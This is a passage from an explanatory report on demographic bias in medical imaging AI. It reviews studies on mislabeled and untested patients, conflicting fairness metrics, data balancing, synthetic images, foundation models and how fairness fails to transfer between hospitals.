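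Real models receive much more information than a patient's group, and this can reduce the effect of wrong labels. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment with chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye. They relabeled a random quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy, trained models on the result and tested them on correct labels. They also measured how well a model could recognize the group from the image alone, and the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

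Where that figure was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where it was higher, accuracy fell, mostly for the mislabeled group. This is probably because a model that cannot tell the groups apart has to learn one rule for everyone, so the correct labels in one group dilute the errors in the other. In the example above, such a model would predict 15% for all patients. Deleting group labels from the data therefore does little to protect patients if the images reveal the group, as chest X-rays do for age, sex and race. Doctors don't miss cases at random. If they mostly miss one group's unusual symptoms, correct labels from the other group may not help as much as they did in this experiment.

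### The same gap can have different causes

A disease rate of 18% in one group and 12% in another can have several causes. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by whether the groups differ in how common the disease is (*prevalence*), how it looks on a scan (*presentation*) or how people label it (*annotation*). For each type, the paper gives one example where the model should use the difference between the groups and one where it should not.

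| What differs | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
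| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they tell osteoporosis from similar conditions | Software labels X-ray reports more accurately in English than in Spanish |

As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would remain if the tool were used in an unbiased setting. The link between age and Alzheimer's would remain, but the language problem should disappear. Nobody can answer this question from the data alone, because the two examples in each row can produce the same patterns in a dataset. Answering it requires knowing how the clinics, referrals and labels worked, and judging which differences are legitimate.

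Balancing the groups corrects some errors, but not those caused by unequal access to care. Suppose a skin clinic's records cover 900 patients from group A, of whom 180 are ill, and 100 from group B, of whom only 5 are ill because most ill people in group B never reach the clinic. If the developer adds 800 more group B patients from the same clinic, the groups will be equal in size, but only about 45 of the 900 patients in group B will be ill, so the group's recorded disease rate will still be 5%.

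The developer could instead sample more ill patients from group B until the disease rates match. This can work if the true rates are equal and the ill patients who reached the clinic resemble those who did not. But matching the rates of Alzheimer's disease across age groups would do harm, because the model would no longer learn that age raises the risk.

When a disease looks different in two groups, training on equal numbers of scans from each can help a model learn both appearances. But if one group's scans all come from late in the disease, equal numbers do not help, because that group's early cases are still missing. Jones and colleagues think it is unclear whether anything but better data can solve this problem in general.

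Including equal numbers from each group does not correct wrong labels, as the referral example shows. Matching the recorded disease rates would give both groups in that example the same predicted risk, but this would be right only because their true rates are the same, which the developer does not know. The 80 ill patients in group B whom doctors missed would still be labeled "healthy". Jones and colleagues suggest relabeling such data by a consistent standard.

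*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tested data balancing on images of handwritten digits. A model had to judge whether each digit was smaller or larger than 5, and red or blue noise at the top of the image usually indicated the answer. When the color no longer matched the answer, the model was right 72% of the time overall, but only 38% for the worst combination of digit and color. Balancing the training data to remove this link raised accuracy to 88% overall and 84% for the worst combination.

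The researchers then made the color depend on both the digit and the group, much as a disease may look different in different patients. With this change, balancing the data left the model with almost no correct answers for the worst-performing group. The images were artificial, but the results show that balancing can correct a model's errors or fail completely, depending on how the data arose.

Data from missing groups is still worth collecting. Jones and colleagues call actively collecting unbiased data one of the simplest and most effective remedies. Their examples show that the new data must also be produced in a better way, such as through earlier scans or consistent diagnoses.

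### Patients whom nobody tested

Wrong labels often result from a decision not to test a patient. *Selective labels* are outcomes known only for patients whom someone chose to test. A developer can either count untested patients as healthy or leave them out, and either choice can introduce errors into the model.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when developers count untested patients as healthy, a common practice in models for sepsis and hospital infections. Suppose doctors test 90% of the ill patients in group A and 60% of those in group B, and the test is always right. The result is the same as in the referral example above. If a hospital follows the model's low predictions for group B, it will test even fewer patients in that group, and the next model will learn from those records.

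Unequal testing does not always produce unequal performance. In simulations, the gap in AUROC between groups grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but stayed at or below 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group, because that group had fewer cases to miss. A gap could also appear when different symptoms predicted the disease in each group. But a model with a small gap in AUROC can still underestimate risk for a whole group.

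Chang and colleagues also looked at real testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, with 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors were less likely to order several common tests for Black patients, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison does not match patients by risk, so it does not prove that doctors undertested Black patients. But a developer who treats "no test" as "healthy" should find out why the rates differ.

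Leaving out untested patients can also cause less obvious problems. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some dangerous heart conditions can occur with a normal ECG, and doctors then rely on symptoms or blood tests that are not in the model's input.

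Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 40 of them are ill. Doctors test 36 of the ill patients and 24 of the others, so 60% of the tested patients are ill. Of the 940 untested patients, 4 (0.4%) are ill. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG. Doctors test 900 of them and find that 280 (31%) are ill, while 20 of the 100 untested patients (20%) are ill. A model trained only on tested patients will predict a higher risk of illness for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one, even though the reverse is true among untested patients.

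Something like this seems to have happened with real patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77 on catheterized patients. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the same scores predicted deaths and other major heart events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

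The two comparisons use different outcomes, and not every heart event comes from a condition that doctors missed, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole failure. Models trained in China on types of heart attack, including ones that show up clearly on an ECG, scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients and heart events. A model trained there on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. The study does not compare demographic groups, but it shows why a model trained on even a huge and diverse set of tested patients may learn patterns that are wrong for untested patients.

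One remedy is to test some patients at random. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, study models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. Once such a model is in use, its advice affects which results are available. They propose adding some randomness to its alerts and giving more weight to results from the kinds of patients who are rarely tested. If one in ten patients of some kind is tested, each result counts for ten patients. In simulations, this recovered the model's true performance. Random testing is reasonable for a cheap blood test but much harder to justify for catheterization, which is invasive.

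### Fairness standards that cannot all hold

Suppose the labels are correct, everyone has been tested and the dataset is enormous. A model can still look unfair by one standard and fair by another if the disease is more common in one group. Take 1,000 people in each of two groups, with 500 ill in group A and 200 in group B. A test finds 80% of the ill people in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are ill:

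| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Missed-case rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The developer could make the rates equal by flagging 160 healthy people in group B instead of 40. But then only half of the people flagged in group B would be ill, so a flag would be weaker evidence of illness in group B than in group A.

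This follows from a formula by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) sets out. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, *v* the share of flagged people who are ill and *m* the missed-case rate, the share of healthy people flagged is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ, unless every flagged person is ill or the test finds no one who is ill.

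In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for risk scores. They consider three standards: the score is calibrated within each group, ill people have the same average score in both groups, and healthy people do too. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal disease rates or the predictions are perfect. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The result applies to doctors' risk estimates as well as to software.

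Better data can reduce the conflict. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show that when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the violations of these standards equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the ill and its share of the healthy. In the example above, group A makes up 71% of the ill and 38% of the healthy, a difference of 33 points. If the mean squared error is 0.12, the total is about 0.04, and halving the error halves the total. Violations in opposite directions can offset each other, so a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

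The conflict may also be mild in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* cites work by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets, which found that the trade-offs are often smaller than the theoretical results imply. A hospital that can accept a difference of a few percentage points on each standard may be able to satisfy them all approximately.

When the conflict is large, someone has to choose, even with diverse data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with rates of 50% and 30% for two groups. Setting a separate cutoff for each group made the error rates equal, but the share of flagged people in the second group who were truly positive fell from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%. The choice depends on what the prediction is for. If a positive screening test only leads to another check, equal missed-case rates may matter most. A doctor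 who applies one cutoff to every patient's risk score needs calibrated scores based on accurate records.

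## Experiments that change who is in the training set

Researchers can test whether diverse data helps by training the same kind of model on different mixes of patients and comparing the results for each group. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues did this with chest X-rays of men and women, and the models did worse on the sex that was missing from training. Researchers still cite that experiment as evidence that a representation gap harms the group it affects. Later experiments, which varied the mix in smaller steps and covered traits besides sex, showed that a group's share of the data matters for some groups and hardly at all for others.

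Most of these experiments keep the training set at or near the same size. If a set with more women also had more images, either change could explain an improvement in the model. With a fixed size, every woman added to the data replaces a man, so the results show the effect of changing the proportions of women and men. They do not directly show what happens when a hospital adds new patients to its existing data.

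### When a group's share matters

Alloula and colleagues used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, images of skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits. They first trained a model on a random sample of each dataset. Then they divided other cases into two groups by a trait such as sex or age and assembled 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group supplied 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the cases. They retrained the last layer of the model on each set and measured its accuracy for both groups. (The last layer is the part of a neural network that turns its internal description of an image into an answer.)

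For each trait, a straight line was fitted to a group's accuracy as its share of the training set grew. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group goes from none of the training set to all of it. The chest X-ray model was just as accurate for older patients when retrained without any of their data. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source collection when retrained without any images from it.

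The effects are modest partly because the models had already seen a random sample of patients in the first round of training. When the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch, the error for a group changed up to ten times as much for the same change in its share of the training data. Even then, leaving a group out harmed performance much more for some groups than for others.

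The researchers checked three common explanations for the difference. A group might benefit most from extra data if it was scarce in the first training set, if the model initially did badly on it, or if it contained very unequal numbers of ill and healthy people. None of these consistently predicted the slopes. For example, patients with medical support devices visible on their X-rays made up less than 20% of the first training set, but the model's error for them did not fall when they made up a larger share of the second.

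### How far apart a model places two groups

A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, with similar lists for images it treats as similar. Alloula and colleagues' *latent separation hypothesis* is that a group's share of the training data matters when the network represents the same disease differently in the two groups. If ill patients have similar representations in both groups, and so do healthy patients, a rule learned from one group will also work for the other. If the groups' representations are very different, the model needs cases from both.

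In the handwritten digit experiment, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers colored the digits red or green. Color has nothing to do with the answer, so a model retrained only on red digits could also classify green ones. But knowing that 1 and 3 are odd is little help with a 7, so when the retraining set contained few digits above 5, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply.

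The researchers measured the separation with the *total variation distance*. For any region of the possible representations, one can compare the share of each group's ill patients that falls inside it. The distance is the largest difference that any region gives. If that region contains 70% of the ill women and 62% of the ill men, the distance is 0.08. It is 0 when the two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

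Suppose the distance is at most *ε* for ill patients and for healthy ones. Train two last layers on different mixes of the groups, and call their overall accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂ and their accuracies for one group *G*₁ and *G*₂. Alloula and colleagues prove that

|*G*₁ − *G*₂| ≤ 2*ε* + |*A*₁ − *A*₂|

If *ε* is 0.03 and the overall accuracies are 85% and 84%, changing the mix can alter the group's accuracy by at most seven percentage points. A small distance guarantees that the mix has little effect, but the mix may have little effect even when the distance is large. The theorem assumes that the representations stay fixed while the last layer changes.

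In the real datasets, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data. To test whether the separation causes the sensitivity, the researchers trained a model to place the groups closer together. This cut the distance by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to zero. The result fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence of a cause because the slope was already very small.

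The hypothesis is useful because a developer can measure the distance before paying for new data. In two large chest X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, groups were furthest apart when they differed in how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, followed by age, ethnicity and gender in that order. Balancing the training data by view or procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

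Alloula and colleagues warn against using their results to avoid investing in data for marginalized groups. A developer could conclude from the results that recruiting more Black patients is a waste of money. The study compared broad categories such as White and non-White, which could hide a smaller group that needs its own cases in the training data. It also measured accuracy against the existing labels, so its method cannot detect bias in those labels.

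### Why equal numbers do not always close a gap

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) found one gap between patient groups that mostly followed the mix of patients in the training data and one that did not. The researchers trained models to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in images from a public archive. To study the effect of sex, they made seven training sets of equal size, ranging from all men to all women, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. To study age, they made three sets: one mostly of younger patients, one mostly of older patients and one balanced. They repeated each experiment with five random divisions of the data and tested the models on balanced sets.

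A standard model did clearly better on men when it was trained only or mostly on men. When it was trained on equal numbers of each sex, or mostly on women, it did about equally well on both. It did better on women only when the training data contained no men, and the gap was smaller than the one favoring men when it was trained only on men. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models rely on features specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this.

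Changing the training mix did much less to narrow the age gap. Patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUROC under all three mixes, and patients over 80 generally had the lowest. The model did best on the younger group even when the mix was weighted toward older patients, with 35% of the images from people over 80 and only 5% from people aged 50 or under. That training set was about half the size of the other two, so the three mixes are not strictly comparable, but its smaller size does not explain why the group with the fewest images had the highest AUROC. The researchers suggest that wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels obscure lesions on older skin. If so, much of the gap is what Chen, Johansson and Sontag call noise, and more images of the same kind will not remove it.

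The standard model did slightly better on people aged 71 to 80 when trained on the balanced set, which had more older patients, than when trained on the younger one. So a group can benefit from more data and still be worse off than other groups. Underrepresentation also doesn't always lead to worse performance. Raumanns and colleagues cite a commercial skin cancer detector that showed no significant difference between the sexes, although men outnumbered women in its training data. It was trained on over 150,000 images, while their own training sets for the sex comparison had about 3,500. In a very large dataset, even a minority group may have enough examples for a model to learn from.

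These results are consistent with the learning curves of Rolf and colleagues, in which a group's own cases help most when their absolute number is small and the group's disease looks different from everyone else's.

### Balancing can move the errors elsewhere

Developers can also balance the data during training by showing the model equal numbers of men and women. Some combine this with *adversarial training*, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the model's internal representation. Training penalizes the model when that prediction is correct, so the model learns to discard information about the group.

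Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tried both on a model that detects pneumonia. Their public dataset had 26,684 X-rays, and 57% of the training data came from men. They tested the model on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other cases from each sex:

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.851 |
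| Pneumonia cases found, out of 250 | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| Missed-case rate | 18% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| False alarms, out of 250 | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

The gap in AUROC fell from 0.045 to 0.026. The gap in false alarms shrank by 12, so women no longer had many more than men, but eight of those 12 came from extra false alarms among men. The model now found ten more cases in men and only one more in women, so the gap in the share of cases found grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Each version of the model had its own cutoff, so part of the change may reflect where the researchers set the cutoffs.

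Whether this is an improvement depends on how the hospital uses the model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*, missed pneumonia may matter more when a model sets the order in which doctors read X-rays. When the model advises on treatment, false alarms can lead to unnecessary scans and antibiotics.

Haupt and colleagues also tested each method alone. Balanced sampling reduced the AUROC gap to 0.027, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.003. This suggests that the shortage of women was not the main problem, but the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the final gap in cases found runs from −0.6 to 12.2 points, so even the widening of that gap could be due to chance.

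### Choosing whom to add

Balancing helps only in some cases, so a developer would like to know which group to recruit before spending the money. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method meant to identify that group from a small sample. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct the data, and tracks how quickly the reconstruction improves as the sample grows. Slow improvement suggests that a group's data is hard to learn from.

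AEquity estimates how hard it is to learn from each group's data and from the groups' combined data. If the combined data is easier to learn from than either group's data alone, the method recommends collecting equal numbers from both groups. If combining the groups makes the data harder to learn from, it recommends concentrating on the group with the more difficult data.

The researchers tried this on nine findings in chest X-rays, starting with 512 Black and 512 White patients. They then assembled training sets of 30,000 images according to the method's advice. The difference in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by between 29% and 96.5% for the findings they highlight. These percentages look excellent, but the scores behind them are mixed:

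| Finding | White patients, before | Black patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

For atelectasis, the model became much better for Black patients and slightly better for White patients. For pneumonia, the gap between the two groups narrowed because the model got worse for White patients. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups, yet the paper counts this as a 29% reduction in bias. A hospital that compared the models only by the size of this gap would choose the one that was worse for both groups.

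The benefit also depended on the model. With a larger network, a vision transformer, the gap for pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) narrowed only from 7.4 to 7.0 points, and both groups' scores fell slightly. Pneumonia detection did improve for Black patients, from 0.771 to 0.784. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the dataset's natural mix. For sex, it recommended equal numbers of men and women, which agrees with the 2020 experiment.

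In a separate test, the researchers used US health survey data to predict deaths. They prioritized data from Black participants and predicted death within five years instead of one, because the five-year label was more comparable between Black and White people. The gap in AUROC fell by up to 80%, and the two changes worked better together than either did alone. This was the only one of these tests of targeted collection that did not use images. In all of them, "collection" meant choosing from existing records.

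### Synthetic images of scarce groups

A developer cannot select more elderly Asian women from a dataset that has almost none. Synthetic images are a possible substitute. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce chest CT slices for a requested sex, age and COVID-19 status. They generated 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, five age bands and diagnosis.

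They then trained a model to detect COVID-19, first on the synthetic slices and then on 585 real ones. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. The model averaged 0.83 across groups defined by age and sex, and its lowest score for any group was 0.52. A model trained on all 58,499 real slices averaged 0.78, but its lowest group score was only 0.17.

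The order of training made a large difference. When the researchers mixed the synthetic slices with 500 real ones from the start, the score for the worst group was 0.16. They attribute this to the real slices being outnumbered 80 to 1 and so unable to correct the generator's mistakes. Average scores were also about 0.12 lower when the synthetic images copied the real data's uneven mix of ages and sexes than when the mix was balanced.

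The generator was trained on 62,829 real slices, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe the method as getting better results from a hundredth of the real data. A hospital with only 585 slices could download the finished generator but could not have built it. The paper's description of its data split implies that the test slices overlapped with the generator's training slices, which may have inflated the scores. The generator was also not very good at depicting age. A separate model recognized the requested age band in only about a third of the synthetic images, compared with the fifth expected from guessing.

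Their other paper, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), deals with combinations of age, sex and race that are missing altogether. In the chest X-ray data, the rarest combinations had only 47 to 92 training images each. CompDiff represents each attribute separately, so in principle it can combine what it has learned from Asian patients, women and people over 80 to generate an image of an Asian woman over 80.

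The researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and asked two radiologists to rate images of the missing patients. CompDiff's images scored 4.17 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.92 for real ones. For showing the requested findings, CompDiff averaged 0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2, and RoentGen-v2, an older generator, scored about zero. The second score is arguably more important, because an image that looks real but shows the wrong disease would give a model a false label.

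Diagnostic models also performed slightly better when trained on CompDiff's images. Models trained only on synthetic X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.796 with CompDiff and 0.785 with RoentGen-v2. After further training on real images, the CompDiff models did better in 40 of 48 comparisons, and the groups with the lowest scores usually gained too. These comparisons are mostly between generators, so they do not show how synthetic images compare with recruiting the missing patients.

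Synthetic images may be more immediately useful for testing. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, a model had an AUROC of 0.878 on 51 real test images, but 0.783 on a larger set of 211. On CompDiff's synthetic images it had an AUROC of 0.777, much closer to the result from the larger set. Across the nine rarest combinations of race, sex and age, the average error in estimated AUROC was 0.023 with CompDiff and 0.074 with the small real test set. For the nine most common combinations, real images were better, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for CompDiff. This test used a single diagnostic model, so nobody knows yet how well the approach works for others.

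### Larger models and better labels

Another hope is that a model trained on enough images will work equally well for everyone without special effort. *Foundation models* learn general features from very large collections of images, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, compared two foundation models with an ordinary model on 243,331 chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. The models had to recognize X-rays with no abnormal finding, so a false positive meant that a model had classified an ill patient as healthy.

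With the ordinary model, this error rate differed by 7.1 percentage points between Black and White patients. The gap was 8.5 points for one foundation model, RadDino, and 6.6 for the other, Google's CXR Foundation. Pretraining the foundation models on far more images made little difference to the gap.

Changing the labels made more difference. In many public X-ray datasets, software used fixed rules to extract the labels from radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a report in the Boston data that noted no sign of pneumonia on the X-ray, but the software recorded pneumonia because it mishandled the negation. Khosravi and colleagues replaced the rule-based labels with labels that a large language model extracted from the same reports. The gap between Black and White patients fell by 18% to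 24%, depending on the model, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults fell by 35% to 46%.

No new patients were added to the data, so at least part of the original gap came from the labels. If the researchers also tested the models against the new labels, some of the improvement reflects better measurement rather than better predictions. Either way, a gap of over five points remained between Black and White patients. Relabeling with a language model can only correct errors made in reading the radiologist's report, so any illness the radiologist missed stays unlabeled.

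Other research on foundation models has had mixed results. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model showed larger gaps between groups than radiologists did across five datasets. In pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples, Mass General Brigham reported in 2024 that larger foundation models partly reduced the gaps. The benefit probably depends on the type of image and the model's earlier training.

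### Demographic shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real medical connection to the disease. *Drop the shortcuts* mentions earlier work showing that COVID-19 detection models may have relied on marks on the X-ray images. A patient's age, sex or race can also serve as a shortcut. If older patients in the training data are ill more often, a model can improve its score by estimating each patient's age and raising its risk estimate for everyone who looks old. It will then give more false alarms for healthy older people and miss more illness in younger patients.

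Jones and Glocker showed that models can recognize sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether this ability goes along with unequal errors. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. Then they froze each model's representation and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from it. The classifier's performance indicated how much demographic information the model had retained.

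Models that retained more of this information had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing normal X-rays and 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues note that a model can contain information about a patient's age without using it, so the correlation does not prove that shortcuts caused the gaps. Using such information is sometimes legitimate, as with age in Alzheimer's disease. The link between race and a disease is harder to judge because it may arise from income or living conditions, which vary from place to place.

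Similar problems appear with microscope images of tissue, in which human pathologists can see no demographic information. *Demographic bias creeps into pathology AI, study finds*, a Harvard Medical School account published by Healthcare in Europe, describes a test of four cancer models on 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

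Some groups had too few samples, but performance gaps also appeared between groups with similar numbers. One explanation is that the models used mutations common in some groups as a sign of a particular cancer, so they did worse in groups where those mutations were rarer. Training on equal numbers of patients from each group would not prevent this.

The Harvard team's remedy, FAIR-Path, trains the model to emphasize differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the gaps by about 88% without adding data from new patients. The team is now working with institutions in other countries to measure the models' bias there, which is important because similar fixes have often failed to hold up at other hospitals.

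### A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another

Yang and colleagues first tested their models on new patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data, and the fixes worked well there. A standard model for detecting an enlarged heart missed cases at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Either adversarial training or giving more weight to the group with the worst results could close this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. Among models for recognizing normal X-rays, however, those with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, as the proofs about conflicting fairness standards would suggest.

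Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not reliably carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient trait they examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

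One example went in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, a model misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, a difference nobody could have known about from the Stanford results.

Raumanns and colleagues saw something similar with skin lesions. All their models did worse on smartphone photographs from Brazil and specialist images from Italy than on the original archive, and the differences between men and women were smaller in these outside sets. When the training data was mostly female, their adversarial model did better on women than on men in both outside sets, but not on the original images.

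Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model when developers have data from only one hospital, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and trait. Models that retained the least demographic information had smaller gaps between groups elsewhere, on average, than models chosen for the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training also did better than the other training methods. These are average results, so they do not guarantee that a particular model will be fair at a particular hospital.

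A hospital that buys a model therefore needs to check it on its own patients. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, gives this advice in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (Trafton) and adds that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. A large hospital in Boston may be able to train a model, but a small clinic with 20 patients from a minority group can neither check nor train one very well.

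### What public image sets leave untested

Almost all of these experiments use a handful of public datasets, many of which come from a single hospital or health system. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four chest X-ray datasets an image came from, and it was almost always right, because scanners, image processing and the mix of patients all affect the images. This makes it hard to predict the effect of adding patients from a new hospital to fill a representation gap. The new images would differ in scanner and procedure as well as in the patients' ethnicity, and Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that these technical differences could have the larger effect.

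The public data also limits which groups researchers can study. Only two of the six chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used, those from Boston and Stanford, record race. Their evidence on whether racial fairness carries over to other hospitals therefore comes from two American hospitals. Asian patients supplied 3% of the Boston images, and the main comparisons by race were between Black and White patients. Income, disability and rural residence hardly appear in these experiments, apart from the AEquity study's one analysis of Black patients insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes.

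Everyone in these datasets had a scan. Researchers can remove some of those patients from the training set and add them back, but they cannot add people whose doctors never ordered a scan.

The labels are another weakness. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample from the Boston and Stanford datasets for Rafferty and Rajan disagreed with many of the recorded labels. Researchers usually test a model against the same kind of labels it learned from, so label bias can go unnoticed whatever the mix of patients.

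An experiment that avoided these problems would recruit people who had not reached the hospital, examine all of them by the same standard, and train a model with and without their data. It would cost far more than rearranging publicly available images, and none of these studies attempted it.

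## Audits of what tools measure and how problems are framed

Experiments that rearrange a training set do not change earlier decisions about what the model will predict, which measurements it will receive and what a hospital will do with its output. An *audit* examines those decisions in a finished tool. The auditor compares the tool's output with an independent measure, such as a blood sample or a count of illnesses, separately for each group.

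*Health Care AI Systems Are Biased*, by Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz (Scientific American, 2020), mostly calls for more diverse data, but the three concede that diverse data does not guarantee an unbiased tool. They name other possible sources of bias: too little diversity among developers and funders, problems framed from the majority's point of view, biased assumptions about the data, and harmful uses of the results. They cover each of these in half a sentence, without an example.

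Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and it works equally well for every group. The clinic could double-book the slots of patients who are likely to be absent, so that those who do turn up have to wait. Or it could offer the same patients a ride. Patients without a car are worse off under the first plan and better off under the second, though the model and its training data are the same in both.

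### Implicit bias and design choices

People often attribute unequal results to *implicit bias*, which occurs when associations about a group unintentionally influence someone's judgment. For example, a doctor who believes in equal treatment may still be quicker to suspect addiction when a Black patient asks for strong painkillers.

Psychologists usually measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version about race, people sort faces and words with two keys. Black faces share a key with unpleasant words in one round and with pleasant words in another. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score that indicates a preference for White people.

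Psychologists dispute what the score means. The same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.5, so one result is a poor guide to an individual. Scores correlate even less with behavior. Greenwald and colleagues put that correlation at about 0.24 in a 2009 review of studies on race, and Frederick Oswald and colleagues put it at about 0.15 in 2013, so scores account for between 2% and 6% of the variation in behavior. Defenders of the test answer that small effects add up over thousands of decisions. But Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies in 2019 and found that procedures that changed people's scores did not reliably change their behavior. Psychologists also disagree about whether these associations are unconscious, because people can predict their own scores fairly well.

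This dispute is about one way of measuring bias in people's minds. Neither the dispute nor a low score on that measure would show that clinicians treat everyone equally.

A design choice can have unequal effects without any such bias. Developers may choose a label because it is cheap and complete, but it may be less accurate for one group. One test is to imagine replacing the people involved with others who have no associations about any group. An unequal result caused by a doctor's implicit bias would disappear, while one caused by the label would remain until someone changed the label. Writers on AI sometimes blur this distinction by calling datasets implicitly biased, as the title of the paper on AEquity does.

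### A program that used cost to find the sickest patients

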